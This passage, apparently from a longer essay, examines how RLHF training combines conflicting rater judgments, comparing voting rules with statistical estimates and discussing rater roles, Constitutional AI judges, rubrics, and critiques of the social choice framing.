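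The overall rate of agreement can't distinguish mistakes from differences of opinion. Suppose everyone has the same opinion but answers wrongly by mistake 16% of the time. Two people then agree if both answer correctly or both make a mistake, which happens with probability 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 16% of people hold the minority view on each question. Two randomly chosen people again agree 73% of the time, which is about the rate among OpenAI's contractors.

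In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) found that taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. A majority label removes both mistakes and minority opinions, and removing either should raise agreement, so the increase doesn't show which caused the workers to disagree. Leaving out the workers who agreed least with others didn't help.

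Asking the same person the same question twice is more informative. In the example with slips, people would agree with their earlier answers only 73% of the time, whereas people with firm minority views would always repeat theirs. Attention tests work for a similar reason, as long as the right answer isn't in dispute. All five raters prefer A to C, so a B-first rater would pass a test made of pairs like that, while someone guessing would get ten in a row right only about once in a thousand tries.

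Filtering raters by their agreement with the researchers' ranking can do worse than either method. In the screening example, the B-first raters match the researchers on a third of the pairs, while someone guessing matches them on half. A cutoff of 40% would tend to keep the guesser and remove the B-first raters, who had thought about their answers.

Raters can also explain their choices or discuss them with each other. NVIDIA asked raters to explain each preference in one or two sentences, and Meta collected explanations for 44% of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Much of their disagreement may have come from one of them overlooking something, although people in a discussion also give way to confident colleagues.

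None of these methods works on a dataset that has one label per pair and no record of who gave it. Ouyang and colleagues collected only one label for most comparisons and acknowledged that several labels for each would help identify where people disagree. They added that the average preference may be the wrong target when they do. For example, if a text mainly affects a minority group, that group's raters might deserve more weight.

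Even a consistent rater who agrees with everyone else may not be judging carefully. Bai and colleagues found that their raters often preferred replies containing broken web links, because the raters rarely checked the links. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' judgments in the same direction. Checks based on agreement would miss such a shift, and collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't cancel it out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways to test for this shift but have not yet shown that it happens.

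Whether agreement among raters is desirable depends on why the developer is asking them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that agreement is a reasonable check when raters are supposed to find a fact or apply the designers' policy, but "clearly out of place" when they are supposed to represent the range of views in a population. A developer who wants to know what the public thinks about a divisive question should expect careful raters to disagree, and near-perfect agreement would be a reason to look again at how the developer chose them.

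## Whether raters, AI judges and written principles count as voters

A laboratory that averages five thermometer readings uses a rule to combine conflicting inputs. Another rule, such as taking the middle reading, would often give a different temperature. But nobody would call the result a collective choice or think that each thermometer was entitled to equal influence over it.

If raters are instruments for measuring how good a reply is, their disagreements are measurement errors, and resolving them, as premise 2 describes, is an ordinary step in data analysis. Premise 4 then fails, because trusting one reading over another doesn't favour any person or value. Whether raters can fairly be compared to instruments depends on what the developer is using them for.

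### Three roles for a rater

Coyne distinguishes three roles: extension, evidence and authority. In extension, raters judge replies as the designers would if the designers had time to judge them all. Designers who disagree with a label can overrule it. In evidence, a label gives the designers a reason to believe something. It may concern a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or a community's views, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. In authority, a label gives the designers a reason to act because of who gave it, even if the designers think it is wrong.

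A lone rater has no such authority. Coyne argues that a group of raters can acquire it if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the company has agreed to follow their decisions. They would then act as a "mini-legislature". Companies seldom explicitly agree to this.

Each role calls for a different pipeline.

| Role | Whom to select | How to check them | How to merge conflicting labels |
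|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Against the designers' own labels, or against each other | A single majority label is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Against each other | A single majority label is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither check | Keep the share of people on each side |
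| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither check | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

The wording of the question can also suggest which role a rater has. "Which best fits company policy?" calls for extension, while "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" calls for evidence about a community. "Which reply is better?" fits any of the roles, so some raters will guess what the company wants while others report their own taste. Coyne suspects that this partly explains why raters often disagree. In the running example, the three raters who prefer B could be answering a different question from the two who prefer A.

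Coyne finds some mixtures of roles incoherent. Authority and extension can't go together, because a developer who removes raters for disagreeing with the designers destroys the independence that gave the raters their authority. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because the raters would be aiming at two standards at once, unless the designer wants to track the facts or the community's views. Authority and evidence combine best. Coyne borrows the philosopher David Estlund's example of a jury, whose verdict people have reason to accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because courts select jurors at random.

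Real pipelines often mix the roles. Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. But OpenAI also asked applicants which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, which suggests it wanted independent evidence. Anthropic's early work seems to fit the evidence role, since raters interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. But Anthropic also ran a chat channel about hard cases, where the researchers' opinions could influence the raters'.

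Coyne recommends choosing a role for each kind of question. Designers can decide the chatbot's tone, experts can judge medical accuracy, and a representative group should decide how the chatbot handles political controversies. If this is right, premise 4 applies with full force only to some of the questions in a single dataset. Equal weights can also matter under the evidence role, but for a different reason, since a pollster who counts some people twice gets the community's views wrong.

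### Voting rules that are also estimates

The dataset and the loss function can be identical in all three roles. Many voting rules are statistical estimates, so the Bradley-Terry model's origin in statistics does not establish that training is measurement.

Condorcet, who discovered majority cycles, saw voting as a search for the right answer. In *Optimal Group Decisions*, Young (1994) gives an example in which 100 voters choose between two options, one of which is better. Each voter has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, and the vote splits 55 to 45. This split is about 58 times (1.5¹⁰) as likely if the majority is right as it is if the minority is right. Majority rule is therefore the best way to estimate the answer, as well as a common way to settle conflicting interests.

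Condorcet assumed that, with three or more options, each voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right about any pair. The most probable ranking is then the one that agrees with the most votes on pairs, which the Kemeny rule picks. But Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, points out that the Borda count sometimes gives a better estimate of which single option is best.

For example, suppose each of the five raters is right about any pair 55% of the time, and all six rankings were equally likely beforehand. Each ranking's probability is then proportional to (0.55/0.45) raised to the number of votes that agree with it.

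| Ranking | Votes that agree, out of 15 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | 11 | 29.4% |
| A, B, C | 10 | 24.1% |
| A, C, B | 9 | 19.7% |
| B, C, A | 6 | 10.8% |
| C, B, A | 5 | 8.8% |
| C, A, B | 4 | 7.2% |

The most probable ranking starts with B. But the two rankings that start with A have a combined probability of 43.8%, compared with 40.2% for the two that start with B, so A is more likely to be the best reply. If the raters were right 60% of the time, B would be narrowly ahead by both measures. Premise 3, that other procedures would settle the same judgments differently, therefore holds even if the raters are only instruments. The developer still has to decide what to estimate and how accurate to assume the raters are.

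Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, start from a voting rule instead and ask whether any pattern of errors would make it the best estimate of the truth. Such a pattern exists for the Borda count. Suppose a rater's chance of putting the best reply in a given position doubles with each Borda point for that position. With three replies, the best one comes first with probability 4/7, second with probability 2/7 and last with probability 1/7. Multiplying these chances over all five raters adds up the points in the exponent, so the likelihoods that A, B and C are best are in the ratio 2⁷ to 2⁶ to 2². The reply with the most points is always the most likely to be best. The same construction works for any rule that awards points by position.

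If voters err independently and with the same error probabilities, no pattern of errors can make the Copeland rule's result always the best estimate. Under that assumption, a ranking that is the best estimate from each of two batches of votes is also the best estimate from the two combined. Conitzer and Sandholm construct two batches that each put candidate *a* first under the Copeland rule but put *b* first when combined.

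Some developers reduce each pair to a majority label because they regard the minority's answers as noise. The majority is a good estimate for each pair taken alone. But training on majority labels ranks replies by the Copeland rule, and assuming that raters' errors are independent doesn't justify using that rule to estimate the whole ranking.

Conitzer and Sandholm also show that if voters' errors don't have to be independent, any voting rule gives the best estimate under some pattern of errors, because one can assume that votes leading the rule to a wrong answer never occur. The objection that the term "aggregation rule" is trivial therefore applies to "estimate" too, unless the developer can defend a particular account of the errors.

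*Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) restates a theorem that connects the two readings. A voting rule maximises the voters' total utility, for some assignment of utilities to votes, exactly when it gives the best estimate under some noise model. This holds because, if each vote's utility is the logarithm of its probability, adding utilities ranks the outcomes in the same order as multiplying probabilities. In the Borda example, the points can stand for how much each rater gains or for how strongly each rater's answer supports a hypothesis, and we can't tell from the arithmetic which the developer had in mind.

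### One calculation for three roles

Young gives the example of a central bank whose five members all want inflation to stay on target and vote on whether to raise interest rates. Two have been right 90% of the time and the other three 60% of the time. The best estimate comes from weighting each member's vote by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is how often that member is right. Each accurate member's vote then counts about 5.4 times as much as each of the others. If those two vote for a rise and the other three against, the rise wins by 10.8 to 3. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the two are right are 24 to 1.

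The same calculation could apply to the five raters. Suppose A and B are answers about a medicine, and the two raters who prefer A are pharmacists with better records than the other three. A should win, and a developer who gave each rater one vote would usually train the model to give the worse answer.

If the raters are instead judging how a chatbot should talk about assisted dying, the same weights would give two people 78% of the votes, with no record of who has been right about the question in the past. The developer might weight raters by their agreement with the company's own labels. The calculation would be the same, but the two raters would get most of the votes because they share the company's opinion. Weighting votes this way represents the public poorly, although it is a sound way to estimate what the company thinks.

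### Whether calling disagreement noise is neutral

Defenders of the social choice framing have a reply to the thermometer comparison. Ge and colleagues write that the standard statistical method suits cases where people see one truth imperfectly, whereas in AI alignment people can have "legitimate differences of opinion". A developer who applies the method to such differences still settles them by treating one side as mistaken, even if the procedure is called measurement. This reply defends premise 2 well wherever raters are reporting their own values.

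The case for treating raters as voters doesn't work against a designer who openly asks them to extend the designer's views. Suppose a newspaper editor asks five junior colleagues which headline the editor would choose. Three say B, two say A, and the editor picks A. The three misjudged what the editor would choose, but they haven't lost a vote. Coyne adds that companies have property, reputational and perhaps free speech interests in how their models talk, at least in matters of style.

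The raters then have no claim to equal influence just because they supplied labels, but the designer still owes an explanation to the people the model affects. Coyne accepts that extension risks elitism and paternalism when decisions have a large impact. The company also takes full responsibility for the views in question and can't present the raters as independent support for them.

The designers' judgment may also combine several people's views. OpenAI's researchers, for example, often disagreed about which of two summaries was better when the choice was hard. When several designers write the rating guidelines, somebody has to settle their disagreements before the raters can apply the guidelines to new cases.

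### Ratings without a settled preference

Both the voting view and the measurement view assume a rater's answer expresses some opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that it often doesn't. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question months apart.

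Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in two datasets of scores on a 100-point scale. In one of them, PRISM, some people had scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points and sorted them by likely cause:

- In 25 cases, they judged that the person had no preference to report. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.
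- In 14 cases, the person seemed to construct a preference on the spot. One neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it can look either balanced or evasive.
- Four cases looked like confusion or careless reading.
- One case looked like a real opinion that had not yet settled.

These proportions describe only repeated ratings that already differed a lot, so they don't show that most ratings are empty. The researchers also relied heavily on the content of the exchange to sort the ratings, since they couldn't ask people what they had been thinking.

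In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning but different wording, and people's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the reworded version.

The less consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is a systematic bias, which more data won't average out.

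But someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency could keep strict raters and remove people who draw finer distinctions, which would be another way of choosing whose views count. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

Two raters can each be consistent and still give answers that aren't comparable. One may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while the other always takes it to mean comforting. Both would pass a test that repeats the same questions, but their disagreement would call for clearer instructions rather than a better voting rule.

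Training counts the scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a greeting like any other data, so premise 2 still formally holds. But if the rater had no preference, nobody loses when other data outweigh those scores, so premise 4 does not apply. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. They doubt this most for unfamiliar and value-laden questions, the same questions on which advocates of the social choice framing most want to count votes.

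### AI judges and constitutions

In many pipelines, including OLMo 3's, a language model now does some or all of the rating. Coyne calls AI feedback a major new trend, because it costs much less than human feedback and early studies found it worked about as well or better.

If one AI model judges every pair and we count the pipeline as starting with that finished judge, it resembles a pipeline with a single rater and has no conflicts between people to settle. If we count it as starting with the people whose writing and comparisons shaped the judge, it inherits whatever method combined their judgments. The claim that every pipeline already contains an aggregation rule is plausible only if we include those people. Even then, the developer may not know who they were or how an earlier company weighted them.

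Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, adds a written list of principles. As Conitzer and colleagues describe it, a model first answers a prompt and then repeatedly revises the answer to fit a principle drawn from the list. The developers train on the final version. Next, a feedback model reads a prompt, two replies and some of the principles. Its probability of choosing each reply becomes training data for a reward model. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model used one principle at a time: "It does not look at every principle every time".

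Conitzer and colleagues suggest that the principles could count as voters. Philosophers of science have likewise treated virtues such as simplicity as voters to study how they might rank competing theories. The idea fits the random drawing well, because for each comparison the procedure picks one principle and records which reply that principle favours. If the feedback model applies the principles faithfully and the other conditions of the Borda theorem hold, training on these labels ranks replies by Borda score, with principles in place of people. Two principles that rank the replies A, C, B and three that rank them B, A, C would put A first, as the five raters did.

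A principle's weight is how often the procedure draws it. If the list has three versions of "avoid harm" and one of "be helpful", and all four are equally likely, avoiding harm gets three quarters of the draws. This is like letting one person vote three times in an election, but in a constitution it could be a reasonable way to give harm more weight, if its authors intended it. Principles have no interests, so unequal weights can be unfair only to the people who would have weighted them differently.

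Constitutions therefore shift part of the question to whoever writes them. Halpern and colleagues say that Constitutional AI has the same aggregation problem "one level up", because writing the constitution means combining preferences about principles. That's true if several people with different views wrote it, but one person could write a constitution alone. In Coyne's terms, designers who choose the principles are extending their own judgment, and the feedback model supplies a kind of evidence, drawn from its training text, about what the words mean and when they apply.

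Collective Constitutional AI lets an outside group, selected to be representative, choose the principles. Coyne sees this as a mixture of authority and evidence, in which the AI judge extends the group's views instead of the designers'. The group has a better claim to speak for the public than contractors hired by the company. But a group can vote unanimously for both "be helpful" and "avoid harm" and still disagree about every case where the two conflict. The vote gives the AI judge no guidance about those cases.

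Conitzer and colleagues propose a way to collect the missing information. People would rank replies and explain each ranking by saying how well the replies satisfy principles from a fixed list. The system would learn to score replies on each principle separately, and learn from people how to combine the scores.

### How often principles leave the choice open

Buyl and colleagues measured how much a list of principles leaves to the judge's discretion. They applied 21 principles from the Collective Constitutional AI project to two public safety datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data (HH) and PKU-SafeRLHF (PKU). For each pair of replies, GPT-4o judged one principle at a time, choosing the reply that fitted it better or indicating that neither did.

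The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs of replies. On the rest, either all the principles that favoured a reply favoured the same one, which the researchers call consensus, or no principle favoured either. Buyl and colleagues measured how often each judge went against a consensus. For each conflict, they recorded which principle the judge sided with, and they used a formula like the Bradley-Terry model to turn these choices into a ranking of the principles. The two right-hand columns below give the share of pairs of principles that a judge ranked in the opposite order to the human raters. Two random rankings would differ on about 50% of these pairs.

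| Judge | Against consensus, HH | Against consensus, PKU | Different priorities, HH | Different priorities, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Reward model (Llama-3 8B) | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Language model after RLHF (Llama-3 8B) | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
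| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

The PKU figure for human raters is for overall preference. It was 20.0% when raters judged helpfulness and 14.0% when they judged safety.

Buyl and colleagues call a choice against the consensus "arbitrary", which seems too strong. A consensus can consist of a single principle favouring one response while the other 20 favour neither. The raters also weren't working from these 21 principles, so they may have had good reasons that the list leaves out. GPT-4o's very low rates of choosing against the consensus mean little, because GPT-4o also decided which responses the principles favoured. The Llama-3 language model went against the consensus on HH about two thirds of the time even before RLHF, which is worse than chance, so it may have been bad at answering the researchers' question.

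In the HH data, human raters gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty, and little to helpfulness and free speech. No principle won every conflict with the others. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered more than a third of the pairs of principles differently from those raters. These models are now old, but the comparison shows that two judges can apply the same written list and settle its conflicts differently. The choice of judge is therefore part of the aggregation rule, even when the public wrote the list.

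Buyl and colleagues compare a rater's freedom to decide which principle comes first to a judge's discretion in court. Precedent and review limit a judge's discretion, but a rater usually just picks a reply, and the resulting dataset doesn't record which principle the rater put first or why.

### Rubrics and automatically checked rewards

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking a reply, often with points for each. Buyl and colleagues give an example that shows why the points matter. A user feels tired and can't concentrate, and the chatbot should be accurate, refer the user to experts and avoid causing anxiety. Suppose one reply warns of several possible illnesses and recommends a doctor, while another tells the user to relax and get some sleep. If the first reply meets the criteria for accuracy and referral, and the second meets only the one for avoiding anxiety, the first wins when each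 criterion is worth one point, but the second wins when avoiding anxiety is worth three.

This is weighted voting among criteria. If several people with different views negotiated the points, they settled a conflict among themselves. If one developer set the points alone, the rubric settles conflicts between that developer's own aims, and it is an "aggregation rule" only in the broad sense that counts principles as voters.

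When rewards come from automatic checks, as they can for mathematics and code, nobody compares replies, so there are no differing judgments to reconcile. People still choose the tasks and write the tests, but whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on how many people prefer it. These rewards are a clear counterexample if "every pipeline" includes all language-model training after pretraining, but they fall outside the claim if it means only preference training.

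Checked rewards were already one of the main post-training methods by 2025. Ghafouri and colleagues consider whether human feedback will matter less as a result, but argue that preferences are still central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. Coyne, also writing in 2026, still calls RLHF the dominant way to align language models. The claim therefore covers a stage of training that remains important, but not everything that shapes a model.

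Developers can also combine the methods in a single reward. Suppose raters prefer a clear explanation with an error in its code, and the reward model scores it 2 points above a less readable reply whose code works. The clear explanation still scores higher if passing a test adds 1 point, but the reply with working code does if passing adds 3. Coyne notes that any single reward signal contains such a weighting, and that the developer must decide whether to base it on the designers' own judgment, on evidence or on the decision of a representative group.

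## Whether rejecting the social choice framing hides the choice

According to premise 5, a developer who drops the social choice framing still uses an aggregation rule, and only the scrutiny of it is lost. A stronger version of the claim is that people who refuse to see training as a collective decision are hiding a decision they have made. "Hiding" could mean that they don't tell the public how training settles conflicts between raters, that they haven't noticed that it does, or that they describe it in terms that prevent anyone from judging it.

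These problems can occur separately. In the running example, pooled training ranks reply A first although three of the five raters prefer B. One company might know this and not disclose it. Another might publish every comparison and all its code without noticing which raters lost out. A third might explain that its reward model recovers the true quality of each reply from noisy labels, giving readers no reason to suspect that any raters lost out. Publishing more would fix the first problem but do little about the other two.

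### What the language of estimation leaves out

The best argument that rejecting the social choice framing hides the choice comes from Halpern and colleagues, who complain that treating reward learning as estimation makes the choice of rule look like a technical detail. Social choice theory has standards for judging that choice, such as unanimity, which the training objective lacks, and researchers can prove whether a method meets them.

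The example of the five raters shows how easily a choice of rule can be mistaken for something else. Two common ways to evaluate a reward model are to measure its average loss and to measure the share of comparisons it predicts correctly.

| Order of the scores | Lowest possible average loss | Comparisons predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.560 | 67% |
| B, A, C | 0.565 | 73% |

A developer who chooses by loss ends up with A, and one who chooses by accuracy ends up with B. In estimation terms they disagree about an evaluation metric, but in voting terms the first is using the Borda count and the second the Kemeny rule, and the choice determines whether three raters or two are disappointed.

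Statisticians can partly answer this with a routine check of how well the model fits. Here, the check would show that the scores predict a 58% vote for A over B when the real figure is 40%. A careful analyst would conclude that one set of scores can't describe all five raters. The analyst can find this conflict without voting theory, but can't use estimation theory to determine what a developer owes the raters on the losing side.

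The complaint doesn't apply where raters are all trying to recall a fact, because calling their disagreement error is then accurate and hides nothing.

### Standards for an AI's role

Some critics reject or limit the social choice framing without going back to describing the problem as estimation. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) oppose the "preferentist" approach, which makes satisfying people's preferences the aim of alignment.

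The usual theoretical argument for combining preferences is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose the AI and all the people it serves obey the axioms of expected utility theory, the people share the same beliefs, and the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Then the AI must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the first assumption because they think rational people needn't obey those axioms and that some options can't be compared. They add that no developer with a realistic chance of building an impartially benevolent AI would have the incentive to do it.

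They would instead have the people affected by each AI system negotiate standards that suit its social role, then align the system with those standards. For example, a self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would help its user without harming others.

All of this is compatible with the claim that training settles conflicts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept the proof that RLHF amounts to a Borda count but dispute what the votes mean. Developers usually ask raters whether a reply is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than what they would personally want as users. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the answers "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments. On this account, RLHF already teaches models the standards of a role, and developers misdescribe it as satisfying preferences. If so, it is also misleading to call the raters' answers votes for what they want.

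Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Counting those answers equally is a reasonable way to learn what users would enjoy, but a poor way to decide what the model should do. They suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. For judgments about harm, a developer might select raters from the people most affected, or even give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

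A veto is an aggregation rule under the broad definition, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss these options as ways of aggregating. But they justify the veto by the respect people owe one another, and they warn against confusing the rule inside a training procedure with the standard that makes an outcome right. A developer who adopted the veto and published the reason for it would settle the conflict openly, using a standard that doesn't come from counting votes.

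The proposal is less convincing where people can't agree on the standards. If an AI system hardly affects outsiders, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let each party run its own system. Otherwise, developers could use the standards that people would hypothetically agree to. Someone then has to work out what those standards are, and if the developer does this in private, outsiders can see no more of the conflict than they could in a pooled dataset.

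Even published standards leave many cases unsettled, because their principles often conflict or favour neither reply. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points out that many of the judgments that settle these cases appear only in the replies a model writes after deployment. An audit based on a fixed set of texts can therefore miss failures if the model's own replies differ from those texts. A company could publish excellent standards and pass such an audit without any outsider knowing how its model ranks honesty against kindness. Buyl and colleagues call this danger "alignment-washing", where an alignment process gives a false sense of ethical compliance.

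### People with claims but no vote

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, understand alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They criticise the popular views that an AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither view gives enough guidance to a system that works in many settings and affects several parties, and that the usual justifications for both are of the wrong kind.

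*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests that rules could set out the proper scope of each party's claims, but somebody has to write those rules. Drawing on democracy, the book argues that the principles should come from a fair process of public deliberation and that people should actively endorse them. The principles may also vary with local customs and with what the AI is for.

Considering people's claims can reveal conflicts that counting raters' votes would miss. Suppose a user asks an assistant for a message to persuade a colleague to cover a shift. One reply invents an illness and the other is honest. If the five raters judge only how well each reply serves the user, they may all prefer the invented illness. Every rule that respects unanimity then favours it, and the data show no disagreement, even though the message deceives the colleague, who is neither a rater nor the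 user.

A defender of the social choice framing can fairly reply that the colleague should have had standing, and Seth Baum says designers can't avoid deciding who has it. But this reply requires a view about whose claims matter before anyone counts votes, and Gabriel and Keeling want to answer that kind of question.

Their proposal starts from conflict between people, so it hardly denies that such conflicts exist. Baum and Slavkovik classify it as an indirect form of social choice because it relies on collective deliberation to produce the principles. This classification matters less than whether outsiders can see how the deliberation works and who takes part.

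In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) also treats alignment as a matter of governance, asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. The framework comes from principal-agent research in economics, which studies what happens when one party acts on another's behalf. Even people who don't think of training as an election will notice that some people lose if they seriously ask whom the system is aligned for.

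### Deciding what counts as a value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that preferences carry too little information. A ranking doesn't record whether someone puts career before relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, the rankings look like a difference in taste, although each side has reasons that the other could examine. Edelman and colleagues also object to principles in plain text, because an instruction to be helpful doesn't settle whether an AI should give a student the answers to a take-home exam.

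Their alternative is "thick models of value", which require a developer to take a position on what a value is. For example, a developer might count only criteria that people see as part of living well, which would exclude acquiring wealth as a means to something else. One existing method, Moral Graph Elicitation, uses a language model to interview people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interview is about what to pay attention to when choosing a response, such as whether the words are kind or supportive. Asking people which advice they prefer would instead probably split them into two camps.

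This can shrink the conflict, since people on both sides of the abortion debate may want the reply to be kind. It also settles part of the conflict in advance. Edelman and colleagues list "follow Biblical teachings" among the ideological statements that a text-based method risks collecting, but a believer might think that following them matters most. Filtering out that answer could have much the same effect as removing that believer from the raters.

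Edelman and colleagues openly choose to fix the form that values take while leaving their content to the people who hold them. They argue that preference methods conceal more, because nobody can ask about every possible pair of options, and whoever picks the questions already has some theory of what matters. They want developers to acknowledge this instead of "maintaining the fiction that preferences are theory-neutral". They also acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations, so it is too early to tell whether these models would leave fewer conflicts unexamined.

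### How counting votes can hide a choice

Developers who embrace social choice can hide moral choices too. Some hope to avoid disputes in moral philosophy by letting people's combined judgments decide. Baum and Slavkovik argue that this only moves the moral choices into decisions such as who takes part, where they are often harder to see.

Their main example is a content moderation system that must decide whether to remove the wartime photograph known as "Napalm Girl". The picture shows a naked child, but it is also in the public domain and an important historical document. Keeping it serves public access and historical memory, while removing it protects the child's dignity. If the system counts the considerations in favour of each option, keeping the photograph wins by two to one. If a single objection is enough to rule an option out, neither option is acceptable, because keeping the photograph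 harms the child's dignity and removing it suppresses history. The moral considerations have to be weighed somehow, even when only one person is deciding.

Now suppose the company puts the question to a vote. Each voter weighs dignity against history privately, and the company records only "keep" or "remove". It could publish a full description of the voting rule without revealing how anyone weighed the two.

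Baum and Slavkovik want developers to state their assumptions and leave the procedure for combining people's judgments open to challenge and revision. They don't conclude that developers should stop combining judgments, but they doubt that the group should decide every question. Someone who objects to nudity might reasonably want their own phone to block such images, whatever most people think.

Knowing the voting rule also tells us little about who controls the inputs. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that either ethical experts or the affected public could decide what data go into RLHF. Two companies could use the same loss function and both obtain a Borda ranking, even if one trained on labels a few experts approved and the other on labels a public assembly chose.

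According to Coyne, designers who defer to raters as independent witnesses, or as representatives of the public, can pass on some of the responsibility for the result because they had grounds not to interfere. A company could therefore benefit from advertising that it defers to its raters while still choosing and correcting them to match its own views. Coyne calls this mismatch between claim and practice misattribution and warns that it can lead to "responsibility laundering".

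For example, a company's screening test could make A the winner by removing two of the three raters who prefer B. The company could then truthfully announce that a majority of its raters chose A, but it would be crediting them with a result that its test produced.

When OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, they rejected the idea that the contractors rating its outputs were voters, and they told readers whom to hold responsible. That statement didn't explain how training resolved the contractors' disagreements, so being open about whose judgment a model follows can still leave part of the procedure unexamined. Critics can still ask how accurately training captured the researchers' judgment, and why people affected by the model should accept that judgment, without treating the contractors as an electorate.

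### What alignment papers disclose

Coyne's review of prominent RLHF papers finds that their reasons for choosing, instructing and checking raters are often partial, implicit or missing. A larger audit by Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, gives some idea of how common such omissions are. The team started from four influential papers, including the InstructGPT paper, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that dealt with value alignment more than in passing. Two team members read each paper and answered a set of questions about it.

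| Finding | Share of papers | How often the readers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't define or describe "values" | 79% | 75% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Names no specific group whose values the AI should follow | 91% | 80% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |

The 91% figure matters most for premise 5, because people can't assess whether a model follows the right people's judgments without knowing whose judgments it follows. But the audit's readers agreed only modestly on the question behind that figure (0.30 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement). The audit also didn't cover whether papers explain how they combine conflicting judgments. Some papers used other researchers' datasets, so their authors may have had little to report about the raters.

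Smart and colleagues' figures on the number of raters are harder to use. They report that 29 of the 94 papers gave the number, but also that 77% of the papers with human raters omitted it. If those 29 papers were the remaining 23%, about 126 papers would have had human raters, more than the whole sample. The readers also agreed on this question only 64% of the time, little better than chance, so we can safely conclude only that many papers omit the number.

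Some authors openly set the question of values aside. Smart and colleagues quote Burns and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that there was "no need to solve human values" before aligning a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe. Smart and colleagues also quote Leike and colleagues, who instead claimed in 2018 that their approach was "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" as long as it received enough feedback. That could be true when one person supplies the feedback, but not when several people with different values do, because training has to give their answers some relative weight.

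The audit shows that scrutiny doesn't depend on the social choice framing. Smart and colleagues think that rational choice and social choice theory describe idealised fictional agents instead of real people, and they want alignment researchers to learn from anthropology. They still investigated whose values alignment research is meant to serve. They also complain that alignment methods combine a simple picture of human nature with mathematics that non-specialists can't easily criticise. A reader who doesn't know voting theory could also find a proof about Borda scores hard to criticise.

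The sample ends in 2024 and consists of research papers, so it can't show what companies disclose about the chatbots people use now. It also can't show whether the framing affects what papers disclose. Testing that would require comparing papers that use voting theory with similar papers that don't, and counting how often each kind explains who the raters were and what happened when they disagreed.

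### The version that holds

Premise 5 is false as a general claim, because some critics of the framing would do more than remove the scrutiny. Some would change the procedure, for example by giving copyright holders a veto or by interviewing people about their values. Others would keep people's judgments as evidence but evaluate the outcome by a different standard, such as whether it treats everyone's claims fairly.

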